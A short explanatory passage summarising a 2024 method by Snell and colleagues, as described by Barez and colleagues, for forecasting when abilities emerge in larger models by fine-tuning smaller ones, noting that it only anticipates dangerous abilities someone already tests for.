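Barez and colleagues describe a more direct approach, which Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed in 2024. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen task, makes an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, Snell's team could use small models to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. A developer can use this method to predict dangerous abilities within that range, but only those that someone has already thought to test for.
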